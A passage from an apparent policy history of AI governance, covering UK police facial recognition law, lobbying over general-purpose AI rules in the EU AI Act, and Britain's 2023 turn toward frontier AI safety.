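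Such a survey records quick reactions from people who may never have thought about the subject. The institute therefore set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council, made up of 50 members of the public who met in Bristol and Manchester in early 2020 and continued online when Covid-19 arrived. They spent about 60 hours hearing from police, developers, regulators and campaigners, and debating among themselves. In 2021 they published 30 recommendations, which mainly asked for new legislation, an independent body to oversee biometrics and minimum standards for the technology. Fifty people can't represent the whole country, and the organiser of such a group has some influence over it through the choice of speakers. Still, the members had heard the police case and weren't opposed to the technology as such. *What we have achieved so far on AI and biometrics*, a page published by the ICO, the data protection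 regulator, lists joint work with the institute on what the public expects.

In August 2020, while the Council was meeting, the Court of Appeal ruled on the first big legal challenge to police facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man backed by the civil liberties group Liberty, had sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. The judges held that the force had broken the law. Its officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, its data protection assessment was inadequate, and it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges also accepted that police could use live recognition under their ordinary common law powers, so ministers could use the judgment as a reason not to legislate. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025)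 cites the case as a ruling that a legal basis exists.

The institute's most ambitious project was a legal review, which it commissioned from Matthew Ryder, a senior barrister, in 2020, after the House of Commons science committee had intervened on the subject, according to the Law Gazette. Ryder and his team examined existing legislation, interviewed people with experience of the technology, took advice from an outside board and compared British law with the EU's draft. *The Ryder Review* (Ryder, 2022) found the rules in England and Wales fragmented, unclear and behind the technology, as BBC's *New biometrics laws urgently needed, review finds* reported. It made ten recommendations, including that police and others suspend live recognition in public until there was a legally binding code of practice, according to IET's *UK urgently needs to regulate biometric technologies, warns review*.

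The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Countermeasures* (2022) came out on the same day and set out the institute's own policy conclusions from three years of work. It included case studies from outside policing, on facial recognition in school lunch queues and on supermarkets monitoring their shoppers. The institute called for new primary legislation, an independent regulator and a moratorium in the meantime. Its page *The Ryder Review and the future of biometrics governance* lists the speakers at the launch as a Labour MP and a Liberal Democrat peer, both from opposition parties, the Biometrics Commissioner and a member of the Citizens' Biometrics Council.

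The Conservative government replied that existing law was good enough. Its 2022 data protection bill would have abolished the Biometrics Commissioner's post, but it fell when the 2024 election was called. In October 2023 Chris Philp, the policing minister, asked chief constables to double their retrospective searches. At that point, the institute's biometrics programme seemed to be good research with almost no effect on ministers.

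The institute returned to the subject in May 2025 with *An Eye on the Future*. According to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*, this time it proposed a law with stricter rules for riskier uses, as in the EU's Act, and an independent regulator to write codes of practice for each use. It also warned that a law covering only live recognition by police would create "perverse incentives for outsourcing law enforcement responsibilities" to companies under fewer obligations, as quoted in Computer Weekly.

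### The police case and the replies

Sarah Jones, who became policing minister in 2025, called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. According to her department's consultation paper, the Metropolitan Police in London made 962 arrests through live recognition in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them for offences involving violence against women and girls. The paper also lists 127 arrests from retrospective searches after the riots of summer 2024. In Croydon, south London, fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The police reported that crime there fell 10.5% against the year before.

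In a Home Office survey of 3,920 people, two in three supported police use of facial recognition. Most found live recognition acceptable for terrorism (88%), for burglary, theft and robbery (76%), and even for antisocial behaviour (56%). Only 8% thought it was never acceptable to use live recognition against crime.

The arrests show that the software finds wanted people, but not how many of them officers would have found anyway. The Croydon figure is even weaker evidence, because the Home Office doesn't compare the district with a similar one that had no cameras, and crime in Croydon may have been falling for other reasons. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 had apparently done nothing wrong that day, though some people will still think the checks worthwhile.

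One objection from critics is that the software makes mistakes. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* recounts how it mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker walking in central London, for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Mistakes are also more common for some ethnic groups. The National Physical Laboratory found that, at one setting, the software police used for retrospective searches wrongly returned a match for about 0.04% of searches on white people, 4% on Asian people and 5.5% on Black people. Ministers published these findings alongside the consultation, but Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* suggests they put them where few people would look. The Home Office has since tested a replacement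 and says it is accurate and without bias, but forces can't start using it until 2027.

The other reply would hold even if the software never made a mistake. To find one wanted man, police scan everyone who walks past, and people who expect to be scanned may stay away from a protest. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi has said that people should be able to live "without being treated as suspicious for who we are or how we look". People who hold this view see a more accurate camera as worse, because police will use it more. This is the main disagreement between the campaigners and the Home Office, and testing the software cannot settle it.

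The Ada Lovelace Institute is closer to the Home Office's position than the campaigners are. It accepts that some uses could be legitimate and asks for a law specifying which. Public opinion fits the institute's position fairly well. In its 2019 survey, majorities supported police use and restrictions on it, and Home Office research in 2025 found broad support alongside worries about misuse and false identification.

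### The Home Office changes its mind

Keir Starmer, who became prime minister when Labour came to power in July 2024, responded to that summer's riots by promising wider use of facial recognition. In November MPs held their first debate on live recognition by police, eight years after the Metropolitan Police first used it, according to Privacy International's *Toward Regulation*. Diana Johnson, then policing minister, held meetings with police, regulators, research institutions, campaigners and companies. Her officials reported a consensus for a clearer and more specific law. In July 2025 Yvette Cooper, the home secretary, promised "a proper, clear governance framework".

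The consultation opened on 4 December 2025. It gave two reasons for legislating: existing rules did not give police enough confidence to use the technology "at significantly greater scale", and did not consistently give the public confidence that police would use it responsibly. It proposed a single oversight body and a law covering only law enforcement.

On 26 January 2026, with more than two weeks of the consultation left, the UK government announced a large expansion of police use of facial recognition. Liberty (2026) accused the government of undermining its own consultation. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, asked it to hold back 40 new camera vans until the consultation ended, but the government carried on.

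By then the EU's Act had become a reference point in the British debate. Siân Berry, a Green MP, asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, whether the new law would match it (Parallel Parliament, *Police Reform White Paper Debate*, 2026). Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) recommended a model inspired by the Act. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advised against copying it, calling its safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The two groups want much the same protections but disagree about whether the Act provides them.

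In April 2026 the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). According to CMS, Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy left officers too much discretion, not that live recognition was unlawful in itself. Bridges had won with a similar argument, but the police now had a more detailed policy. The ruling took away some of the legal pressure on ministers to act, but they went ahead anyway.

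In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government committed to legislation but did not agree to pause the use of facial recognition. It will create an independent watchdog that can seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Police will need intelligence that wanted people could be in an area before they scan it, and independent testers will have to check the software for bias. The government will also write a statutory code for police and a separate one for businesses.

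William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said it does not explain how to measure necessity and proportionality, how the rules will be enforced on businesses, or whether the watchdog will have enough money. These points will determine how strict the law is, and the government has left them for the Police Reform Bill.

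### What the institute changed in Britain

The Home Office's consultation is good evidence that officials knew the institute's work. In it, they welcomed three reports by name: the Ryder Review, *An Eye on the Future* and a 2024 study from the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research. Few institutes get that much recognition in a government document. This recognition proves that the institute had access but little more, because officials had already decided to legislate when they wrote the consultation.

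The timing is mixed evidence of influence. Ministers ignored the research of 2019 to 2022 for at least two years, so it can't have prompted their decision on its own. *An Eye on the Future* came out shortly before Cooper's promise, but the government was already talking to all sides by then.

The government's plan resembles the institute's recommendations. Both include an independent regulator, codes of practice and rules that Parliament can extend to new technologies. But these are common ideas, and the Home Office had its own reason to want a single regulator, because it already had a confusing collection of them. The match in the law's scope is more interesting. In December 2025 the government proposed to cover only law enforcement. In November 2026 it said that the framework would also apply to other public bodies and that businesses would get a statutory code. The institute had warned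 in May 2025 about leaving these out. It probably had some influence on the change but was not the only cause, since JUSTICE also asked for a wider scope and Webster welcomed it.

Other explanations account better for the decision to legislate at all. In their options assessment, officials mention many letters from the public, campaign groups and MPs, and say the department has faced court cases. Liberty's investigation of facial recognition also reached Parliament. Webster (2026) lists it among the issues that the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, had raised with the home secretary. Companies wanted clear rules as well, and techUK publicly supported the plan. Above all, the police wanted legal certainty so that they could expand their use of facial recognition.

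The response to the proposed moratorium supports this reading. In 2022, Ryder and the institute asked police to stop using live recognition until the law was ready. Their other recommendations could help police use the technology with more confidence. The moratorium was the only one that would have restricted them immediately, and no government accepted it. The institute seems to have influenced the design of a law that ministers wanted for other reasons, without getting the technology restricted in the seven years after its first survey.

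### Why the outcomes differed

The most important difference was that the EU had a bill to amend. The Commission had promised to regulate AI before Reclaim Your Face began, and it published its proposal less than four months after the campaign's petition was registered. Britain had no comparable bill that could carry the Ryder Review's recommendations. The only relevant bill before Parliament at the time, on data protection, would have weakened oversight, so an institute that persuaded backbench MPs would still have had no clause for them to support.

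Reclaim Your Face also had allies with the power to write law. No government controls a majority in the European Parliament, so a coalition of left-wing, green and liberal groups could win a vote for a ban there even if many national governments opposed it. In Britain the government normally controls both the timetable and the votes. Privacy International also found that some MPs did not know whether police were using facial recognition in their own constituencies.

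Police demand for live facial recognition had opposite effects in the EU and Britain. The EU ban has exceptions because national governments defended their police forces' freedom to use the technology in future. But most European forces had little experience of it, so even a strict rule would have taken little away from them. Police in England and Wales could point to arrests and had vans on order. Their demand helps explain why ministers rejected a pause and eventually wanted a law.

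The resulting rules are likely to differ greatly. In the EU, a judge or an independent authority must approve live identification, which is allowed only for grave crimes and emergencies. Under current guidance in England and Wales, a police superintendent can approve it, or an inspector when time is short, and the Home Office is still deciding which offences are serious enough. Unless the Police Reform Bill turns out much stricter than the November plan suggests, British police will keep using live recognition for purposes that Article 5 prohibits.

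Scotland is a useful comparison because it shares Britain's politics, but its police had not started using live facial recognition cameras. Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Scottish government said it would make sure police use was lawful before any deployment. Ryder had recommended the same order for England and Wales, but police there had already been using the cameras for six years.

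## General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 already contained a ban that campaigners against facial recognition wanted to widen, but it had no rules for general-purpose AI. The final law has several, and the strictest apply to models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lobbied for such rules from 2021 onwards, so this episode is a good test of whether an institute concerned with catastrophic risks can change an EU law.

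### A law about specific uses

The Commission modelled its proposal on product safety law. A company would declare what its system was for, and this "intended purpose" would determine its duties. A few uses would be illegal. High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, would require documentation, testing and human oversight. Most other systems would face few rules or none.

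GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has no single purpose. Customers could use it to write advertisements, summarise medical notes or rank CVs. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compare regulating such models by purpose to fitting a square peg into a round hole. If a small EU firm had built a CV-ranking tool on GPT-3, the 2021 proposal would have required the firm to meet all the rules for high-risk systems, including those on training data. OpenAI, which had chosen the data, would have had almost no obligations.

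FLI opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, and Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, ran its European policy work. FLI sent the Commission a consultation response that August. Brakel's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) argued that future systems would be even more general than GPT-3, so companies should have to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, not just a short list of stated purposes.

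### The Council's exemption and its reversal

The first draft of the Act to mention general-purpose AI exempted it. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, asked governments for written comments on the first 29 articles. Eighteen replied, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), and Slovenia used their comments to draft a compromise. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes Slovenia's explanation of the new Article 52a. Slovenia described general-purpose systems as those able to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition or translation, and explained that releasing one would not in itself create any duties. Only a company that gave the system a specific purpose would count as its provider, the Act's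 term for the business responsible for it.

The Future of Life Institute responded in March 2022 with three draft articles of its own, set out in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*. Article 4a would make providers of general-purpose systems meet the Act's accuracy and cybersecurity standards in full and its other high-risk standards as far as possible. Providers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. Article 4b would require an outside body to check each system before it went on sale. Under Article 4c, a company that adapted a system for a high-risk use would share responsibility with the original developer.

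The Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued for this without warning about extinction. In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), its staff wrote that existing systems had shown anti-Muslim bias, repeated extremist content and revealed personal data. They added that a single flaw in a model could spread to hundreds of products, and that small European firms would have to answer for American systems they could not inspect. FLI took the point about small firms largely from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI.

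On 13 May 2022 France, which had taken over the presidency, reversed the Slovenian approach. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) shows that the new text deleted the exemption and covered any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose. Providers would have to meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems and help the companies building on their products. The definition published by the Council of the EU (2022) applied whether a company sold its system or released it as open source.

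The French draft put these rules in Articles 4a to 4c, the numbers FLI had used two months earlier. The shared numbering is weak evidence of FLI's influence, because the French presidency had already moved Slovenia's article to 4a earlier in the year (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). FLI's definition of a general-purpose system also copies Slovenia's list of functions almost word for word, so here the institute borrowed from the Council. FLI credited the German MEP Axel Voss with suggesting a similar definition, and the Council never accepted the outside checks in FLI's Article 4b.

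Still, the reversal came more than six months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused it. FLI was one of the few organisations that had given officials detailed legal text, and it kept looking for allies. In June its researcher Risto Uuk wrote *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* with Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022). They gave the example of a Meta language model that its own developers said tended to produce toxic language and harmful stereotypes, and objected that the draft Act left the people using such a model responsible for its safety. A civil society letter on general-purpose AI followed in October, according to FLI's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*.

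### What Politico found in 2022

In November 2022 Politico examined FLI's work in Brussels. According to a summary by NEWS.am, it found that FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side. Most people agreed that FLI's three-member team was effective. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, called the lobbyists "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise, though he found them sometimes "a bit too worried about technology". His praise is useful evidence, but FLI had welcomed Voss's definition, so it didn't need to persuade that office.

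FLI also wanted a wider ban on manipulative AI. The Commission had proposed to ban only "subliminal" techniques, which Brakel thought would leave loopholes. Politico reported that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work, was pushing for a broader ban. The final Article 5 covers deliberately manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. It also applies when a system has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody intended this, as FLI had asked in 2022. FLI had also proposed that the harm be "significant", a word it took from Voss. It wanted the ban to protect society at large too, but the final text protects only individuals and groups.

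Some of the people Politico described worried that FLI would draw attention to unlikely threats and away from more pressing problems. FLI's written proposals from 2022 give this worry little support, since they are mostly about bias, small companies and who should pay for compliance. One contributor to *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, doubted that the Council's new section had any more to do with controlling artificial general intelligence than the rest of the Act did. The worry is more reasonable for 2023, when FLI wrote more about weapons and its letter calling for a pause had made it famous.

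In December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the Council agreed its position. It kept general-purpose systems inside the law but left the Commission to decide later exactly which duties they would have. Article 4c also let a developer avoid those duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying monitor, argued in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (February 2023) that a "lobby blitz" by technology companies had caused the delay. This is compatible with Politico's account, since the companies had failed to keep these systems out of the law but had gained a delay and the Article 4c exemption.

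### ChatGPT and the Parliament's position

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. That March, Tudorache and his co-leader, Brando Benifei, proposed to classify as high-risk systems that write complex text without human oversight. Voss objected that this would include many activities that were not risky at all.

The Parliament adopted a narrower rule in June. Article 28b covered foundation models, meaning models that are trained on broad data and that other companies can adapt for many tasks. Providers would have to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of models that generate content would also have to tell people that a machine had produced the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

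The Council of the EU later compared its own approach with the Parliament's and said both aimed to share responsibility more fairly between developers and the companies that build on their models. The Council's approach depended on whether someone might use a system for a high-risk purpose, while the Parliament's applied to the model itself, however customers used it. The final Act kept the Parliament's principle.

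### The AI Now brief

In April 2023, while MEPs were still negotiating the Act, the AI Now Institute published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak et al., 2023) with several partners, including the Mozilla Foundation and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. The brief's argument was based entirely on existing or near-term harms. The AI Now Institute says more than 50 people and organisations signed it, and the Mozilla Foundation gives the number as 57.

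Gebru and colleagues point out that developers make the most important choices about a model before anyone knows what customers will do with it. If a company trains a model on text full of racial stereotypes, the model can reproduce them in a hiring tool, a chatbot and a benefits system. It can also reproduce private phone numbers and medical records that it has memorised. A company that builds on the model usually can't see the training data, so it can't fully correct these faults. Gebru and colleagues conclude that the original developer must be responsible during data collection, training and testing, and that a legal disclaimer should not release it from that responsibility.

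They also wanted a broad definition, because rules written only for chatbots would not cover less prominent systems, such as a statistical model that an agency could adapt to allocate welfare benefits. They warned against relying on narrow tests, because a face recognition system can score well on average but do much worse for women and ethnic minorities, and researchers had not agreed on what to test in newer language models.

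The signatories included AlgorithmWatch and a staff member of Access Now, a digital rights organisation. They also included six people from GovAI, Jess Whittlestone of CLTR, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation focused on catastrophic risk. Nobody signed for FLI. Gebru had been one of the angriest critics of its pause letter only weeks before.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's position

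The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), a briefing for the trilogue negotiators, proposed stricter rules than the Parliament had. It compared foundation models to the riskiest class of medical devices in the US and called for independent checks before release. Developers would have to release a model to a limited group of users first and tell regulators when they began a large training run. Open-source models would not get a blanket exemption, though a new EU AI Office could exempt some that served the public interest.

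Ada was more cautious about extra rules for the most powerful models. It thought they might be necessary, but that nobody had yet settled how to define which models they should cover. It listed possible criteria, including the money and computing power used in training, test results, and the number of users, for which it suggested a threshold of 45 million. It preferred to let the AI Office decide which models qualified and review any threshold every 12 months.

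The documents show how much the institutes were borrowing from each other by then. Ada's objection to the disclaimer clause says that smaller companies "lack the resources, access, and ability to mitigate all risks", and these exact words appear in the AI Now brief six months earlier. Ada took the idea of reporting training runs from an article for GovAI by Nikhil Mulani and Whittlestone. FLI's 2023 position paper, in turn, cites Ada's work on supply chains. (Ada and FLI also describe outside checks in almost identical language, but both copied it from the Commission's own draft.)

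AlgorithmWatch was making its own proposals at the same time. Its paper *The AI Act and General Purpose AI*, written with a University of Amsterdam laboratory, put more weight on the imbalance of power between the companies and their customers.

### Industry lobbying

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, from November 2023, is the best account of the companies' lobbying. It draws on MEPs' meeting records and documents released under freedom of information laws. MEPs registered 277 meetings about AI in 2023 up to mid-October, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. Senior Commission officials met industry 84 times, civil society 12 times and academics once. MEPs held the most meetings in March, when Benifei and Tudorache made their high-risk proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory had already counted at least 565 meetings between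 MEPs and business interests over the Act before then, according to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had made the same argument before releasing ChatGPT. If lawmakers had agreed, the companies building on a model would have had nearly all the duties. Once the Parliament had adopted Article 28b, the large AI companies concentrated on its details. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models not yet on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the rules on copyright and environmental impact. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions, laid out like the negotiators' working text.

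Meetings prove only access, as does an institute's seat on a panel. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has no reason to understate lobbying's effects. The companies also failed to keep Article 28b out of the Parliament's position. A more revealing document is Microsoft's request on 13 October for rules covering only the most capable models, made four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for them. This suggests that Microsoft was very well informed about the negotiations, but not that it invented the tier.

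Corporate Europe Observatory also believes that talk of existential risk helped the companies by giving their executives access to political leaders and letting them make voluntary promises about the distant future while their products did harm in the present. AlgorithmWatch was still making this case in April 2026, when Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) contrasted the AI companies' approach with the tobacco companies' calls for more research. But in Brussels the companies were asking for fewer rules on models while FLI and AI Now were both asking for more, so if FLI's warnings helped the industry there, they did so indirectly.

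### France, Germany and Italy object

European start-ups had a stronger argument than the American companies, because governments wanted them to succeed. Mistral AI, a French company, launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. One of its advisers, the former digital minister Cédric O, said that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped organise an open letter against the rules from 150 European companies. Germany also had a language model developer, Aleph Alpha.

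By October 2023 the trilogue negotiators were discussing a stricter tier for "very capable foundation models", with regular outside checks. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules on foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The three governments wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead and publish model cards, short documents describing how a model works and where it fails. France had reversed the exemption for general-purpose AI eighteen months earlier, before the French AI company Mistral was founded.

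The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) responds to the objection that the law regulates products, not the components behind them. It argues that OpenAI's models are products because the company charges for access to them. It also argues that voluntary codes are too weak, since X, formerly Twitter, left the EU's code on disinformation. It adds that model cards had existed since 2019, with companies writing their own. The paper mentions models that could give instructions for making weapons or spreading pathogens, which had not been part of FLI's case in early 2022. It still relies on the argument about small firms, and cites a European alliance that represents 45,000 of them and wanted the duties to fall on the original developers.

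The dispute nearly ended the Act. On 6 December, negotiators circulated a *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which freed many open-source models from most duties. This suited Mistral, which published some of its models openly. On 8 December, after 36 hours of negotiation, the three institutions agreed on binding rules that were strict for only a few models. In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) attributes the weakening of the rules to the European start-ups rather than the big American companies. The thesis is modest evidence, but the timing fits, since the Parliament had resisted the American companies until June and gave way only after the start-ups had persuaded their governments.

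The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

### Articles 51 to 55

The final Act has two levels of duty. The first, in Article 53, applies to providers of all general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, explain a model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers don't need the documentation, but must meet the two copyright-related duties. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

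Article 55 places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes threats to public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and a later code of practice listed specific risks.

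Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Running 10,000 chips at 400 trillion operations a second each would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold, while outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at around 2 × 10^25.

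A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Article 52 lets the provider argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject this argument. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of business customers, and change the threshold as technology improves.

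Training computation is a convenient measure because a company knows it before release and will find it hard to disguise. In 2023 it was also a rough guide to a model's abilities, but it becomes less accurate as developers learn to build capable models with less computation. It also doesn't measure bias, so a small model that ranks CVs unfairly could affect thousands of applicants while falling far below the threshold. The threshold therefore suits people worried about catastrophe better than people worried about discrimination, although the governments' wish to spare European companies did more than any institute's advice to confine the stricter duties to so few models.

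No institute can claim credit for the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentioned computation as one possible measure without giving a number, and the Future of Life Institute's position paper didn't ask for a threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used a computation threshold for reporting duties in the United States, but set it ten times higher, at 10^26.

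### What each side asked for and got

FLI published its final demands in July 2023. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) wanted all general-purpose systems in one category, with stricter duties than the Parliament had proposed. The table compares the demands in this paper and the AI Now brief with the companies' requests, as Corporate Europe Observatory reported them.

| Issue | FLI | AI Now group | Large companies | Final Act |
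|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All general-purpose systems | A broad range, not only chatbots | Only the most capable (Microsoft), and only in high-risk uses (Google) | Basic duties for all, with exemptions for open source; risk duties for the most capable |
| Who is responsible | Developers and those who adapt the model; no escape by disclaimer | The same | Mainly the companies that apply the model | Developers and those who adapt it; a disclaimer no longer removes the duties on models |
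| Testing | Outside assessment before sale | Broad scrutiny, with no reliance on narrow benchmarks | No compulsory independent experts (Microsoft) | Providers test the most capable models; outside testers are optional |
| Checks on customers | Compulsory | No demand | Microsoft and OpenAI favoured some checks | None |
| Training data | The Parliament's rules, for all systems | Developers accountable for data choices | No copyright disclosure | Published summary and a copyright policy |
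| Legal force | Binding rules in the Act itself | Binding rules | Voluntary commitments (Microsoft) | Binding rules, with a code of practice as one way to comply |

The companies lost on the principle and on copyright but won on independent checks, which both Ada and FLI had considered essential. They also did fairly well on the environment, where Microsoft had asked for a focus on energy rather than environmental impact. The Act requires companies to record a model's energy use in documents for regulators, not for the public. The escape clause that FLI, Ada and AI Now had all attacked disappeared from the rules on models. A small part of it remains in Article 25, under which a provider that rules out high-risk use need not give documentation to a company that later makes its system high-risk.

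The final definition has some of FLI's wording. Brakel and Uuk had stressed that a general-purpose system can perform many "distinct" tasks, and the Act refers to "a wide range of distinct tasks", but the Parliament's text already said "distinctive". The Act's use of a single category of general-purpose AI matches FLI's position more closely. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, note that the Parliament's separate category of foundation models disappeared from the final law and that FLI had recommended treating the categories together. The Council had used a single category since 2021, though, so FLI was supporting the Council's existing position.

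### Whether FLI started the change

Brakel of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) raised the problem of general-purpose AI in August 2021, before the Council had written anything about it, but the Council first responded by exempting such systems. FLI did not start the regulation of these systems, and governments and companies would have needed some rule for them anyway, because the Commission's scheme couldn't classify them.

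FLI's lobbying probably helped speed up the Council's reversal on general-purpose AI in the first half of 2022. The Council changed its mind before ChatGPT was released and soon after FLI had circulated detailed amendments, and Politico's interviewees thought FLI was effective. But Voss and ALLAI were making similar arguments, the French text was much weaker than FLI's, and no published Council document shows an official relying on FLI's draft. Without FLI's lobbying, the reversal might still have happened, perhaps under a later presidency.

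After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, FLI was one of many organisations asking for rules that the Parliament would very likely have written anyway. ChatGPT is enough to explain the attention to general-purpose AI. FLI's earlier work still mattered a little, because by then the Council had accepted that developers should have duties. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy therefore had to argue for withdrawing something governments had already agreed to, which is harder than preventing it.

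The agreement between the two groups of institutes helped keep developers responsible. A company could dismiss FLI as a body funded by billionaires with strange fears, or AI Now as hostile to the industry, but it was harder to dismiss both when they wanted the same thing for different reasons. MEPs who cared about discrimination and MEPs who cared about weapons could vote for the same article. The agreement helped much less on independent testing, where Ada and FLI wanted outside assessors but AI Now's group distrusted the available tests. The governments that objected in November also cared more about Mistral and Aleph Alpha than about either view.

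## Britain's turn to frontier AI safety, 2023 to 2025

British ministers promised not to legislate on AI while EU negotiators were working on a law. With no bill to amend, institutes in London and Oxford worked through briefings, advice and staff on loan to the government. The government's AI policy in March 2023 hardly mentioned catastrophic risks. By November, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted an international summit on frontier AI, the usual British term for the most capable general-purpose models, and had founded a public body to test those models for dangerous abilities.

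### The March white paper

British politicians had mostly worried about ordinary harms. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, follow the policy from 2016, when a House of Commons committee raised the problem of biased systems. Two years later a House of Lords committee considered superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and decided that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Extreme risks came up now and then. Boris Johnson asked the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", and officials proposed some future work on catastrophic dangers at the end of their National AI Strategy in 2021. But in July 2022 the government told regulators to leave hypothetical risks aside. (All three authors of this history work at GovAI, so they have an interest in how people remember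 the period, though they claim little credit for their employer.)

In its white paper of 29 March 2023, the UK government still planned to have existing regulators apply common principles to the uses of AI in their own fields, with no new law for the time being. It illustrated AI with streaming services that recommend films and satnavs that predict traffic, and warned that heavy-handed rules could slow adoption. It mentioned existential risk only briefly, as an example of the unlikely but severe dangers that a central team should monitor. ChatGPT had been released four months earlier, and the government admitted that models like it might not fit the scheme, but thought it "premature" to regulate them.

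### From the pause letter to the summit

Ten weeks later Sunak announced the summit. The table gives the order of events in 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | FLI publishes its pause letter |
| 29 March | The government publishes its white paper |
| 13 April | The *Financial Times* publishes Ian Hogarth's article on the race to "God-like AI" |
| 24 April | The government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce |
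| 24 May | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic meet Sunak |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 18 June | The government puts Hogarth in charge of the taskforce |
| July | GovAI, CLTR and company staff publish a paper on regulating frontier AI |
| September | The taskforce names its advisers and first partners |
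| 1–2 November | Sunak hosts the summit at Bletchley Park and launches the AI Safety Institute |

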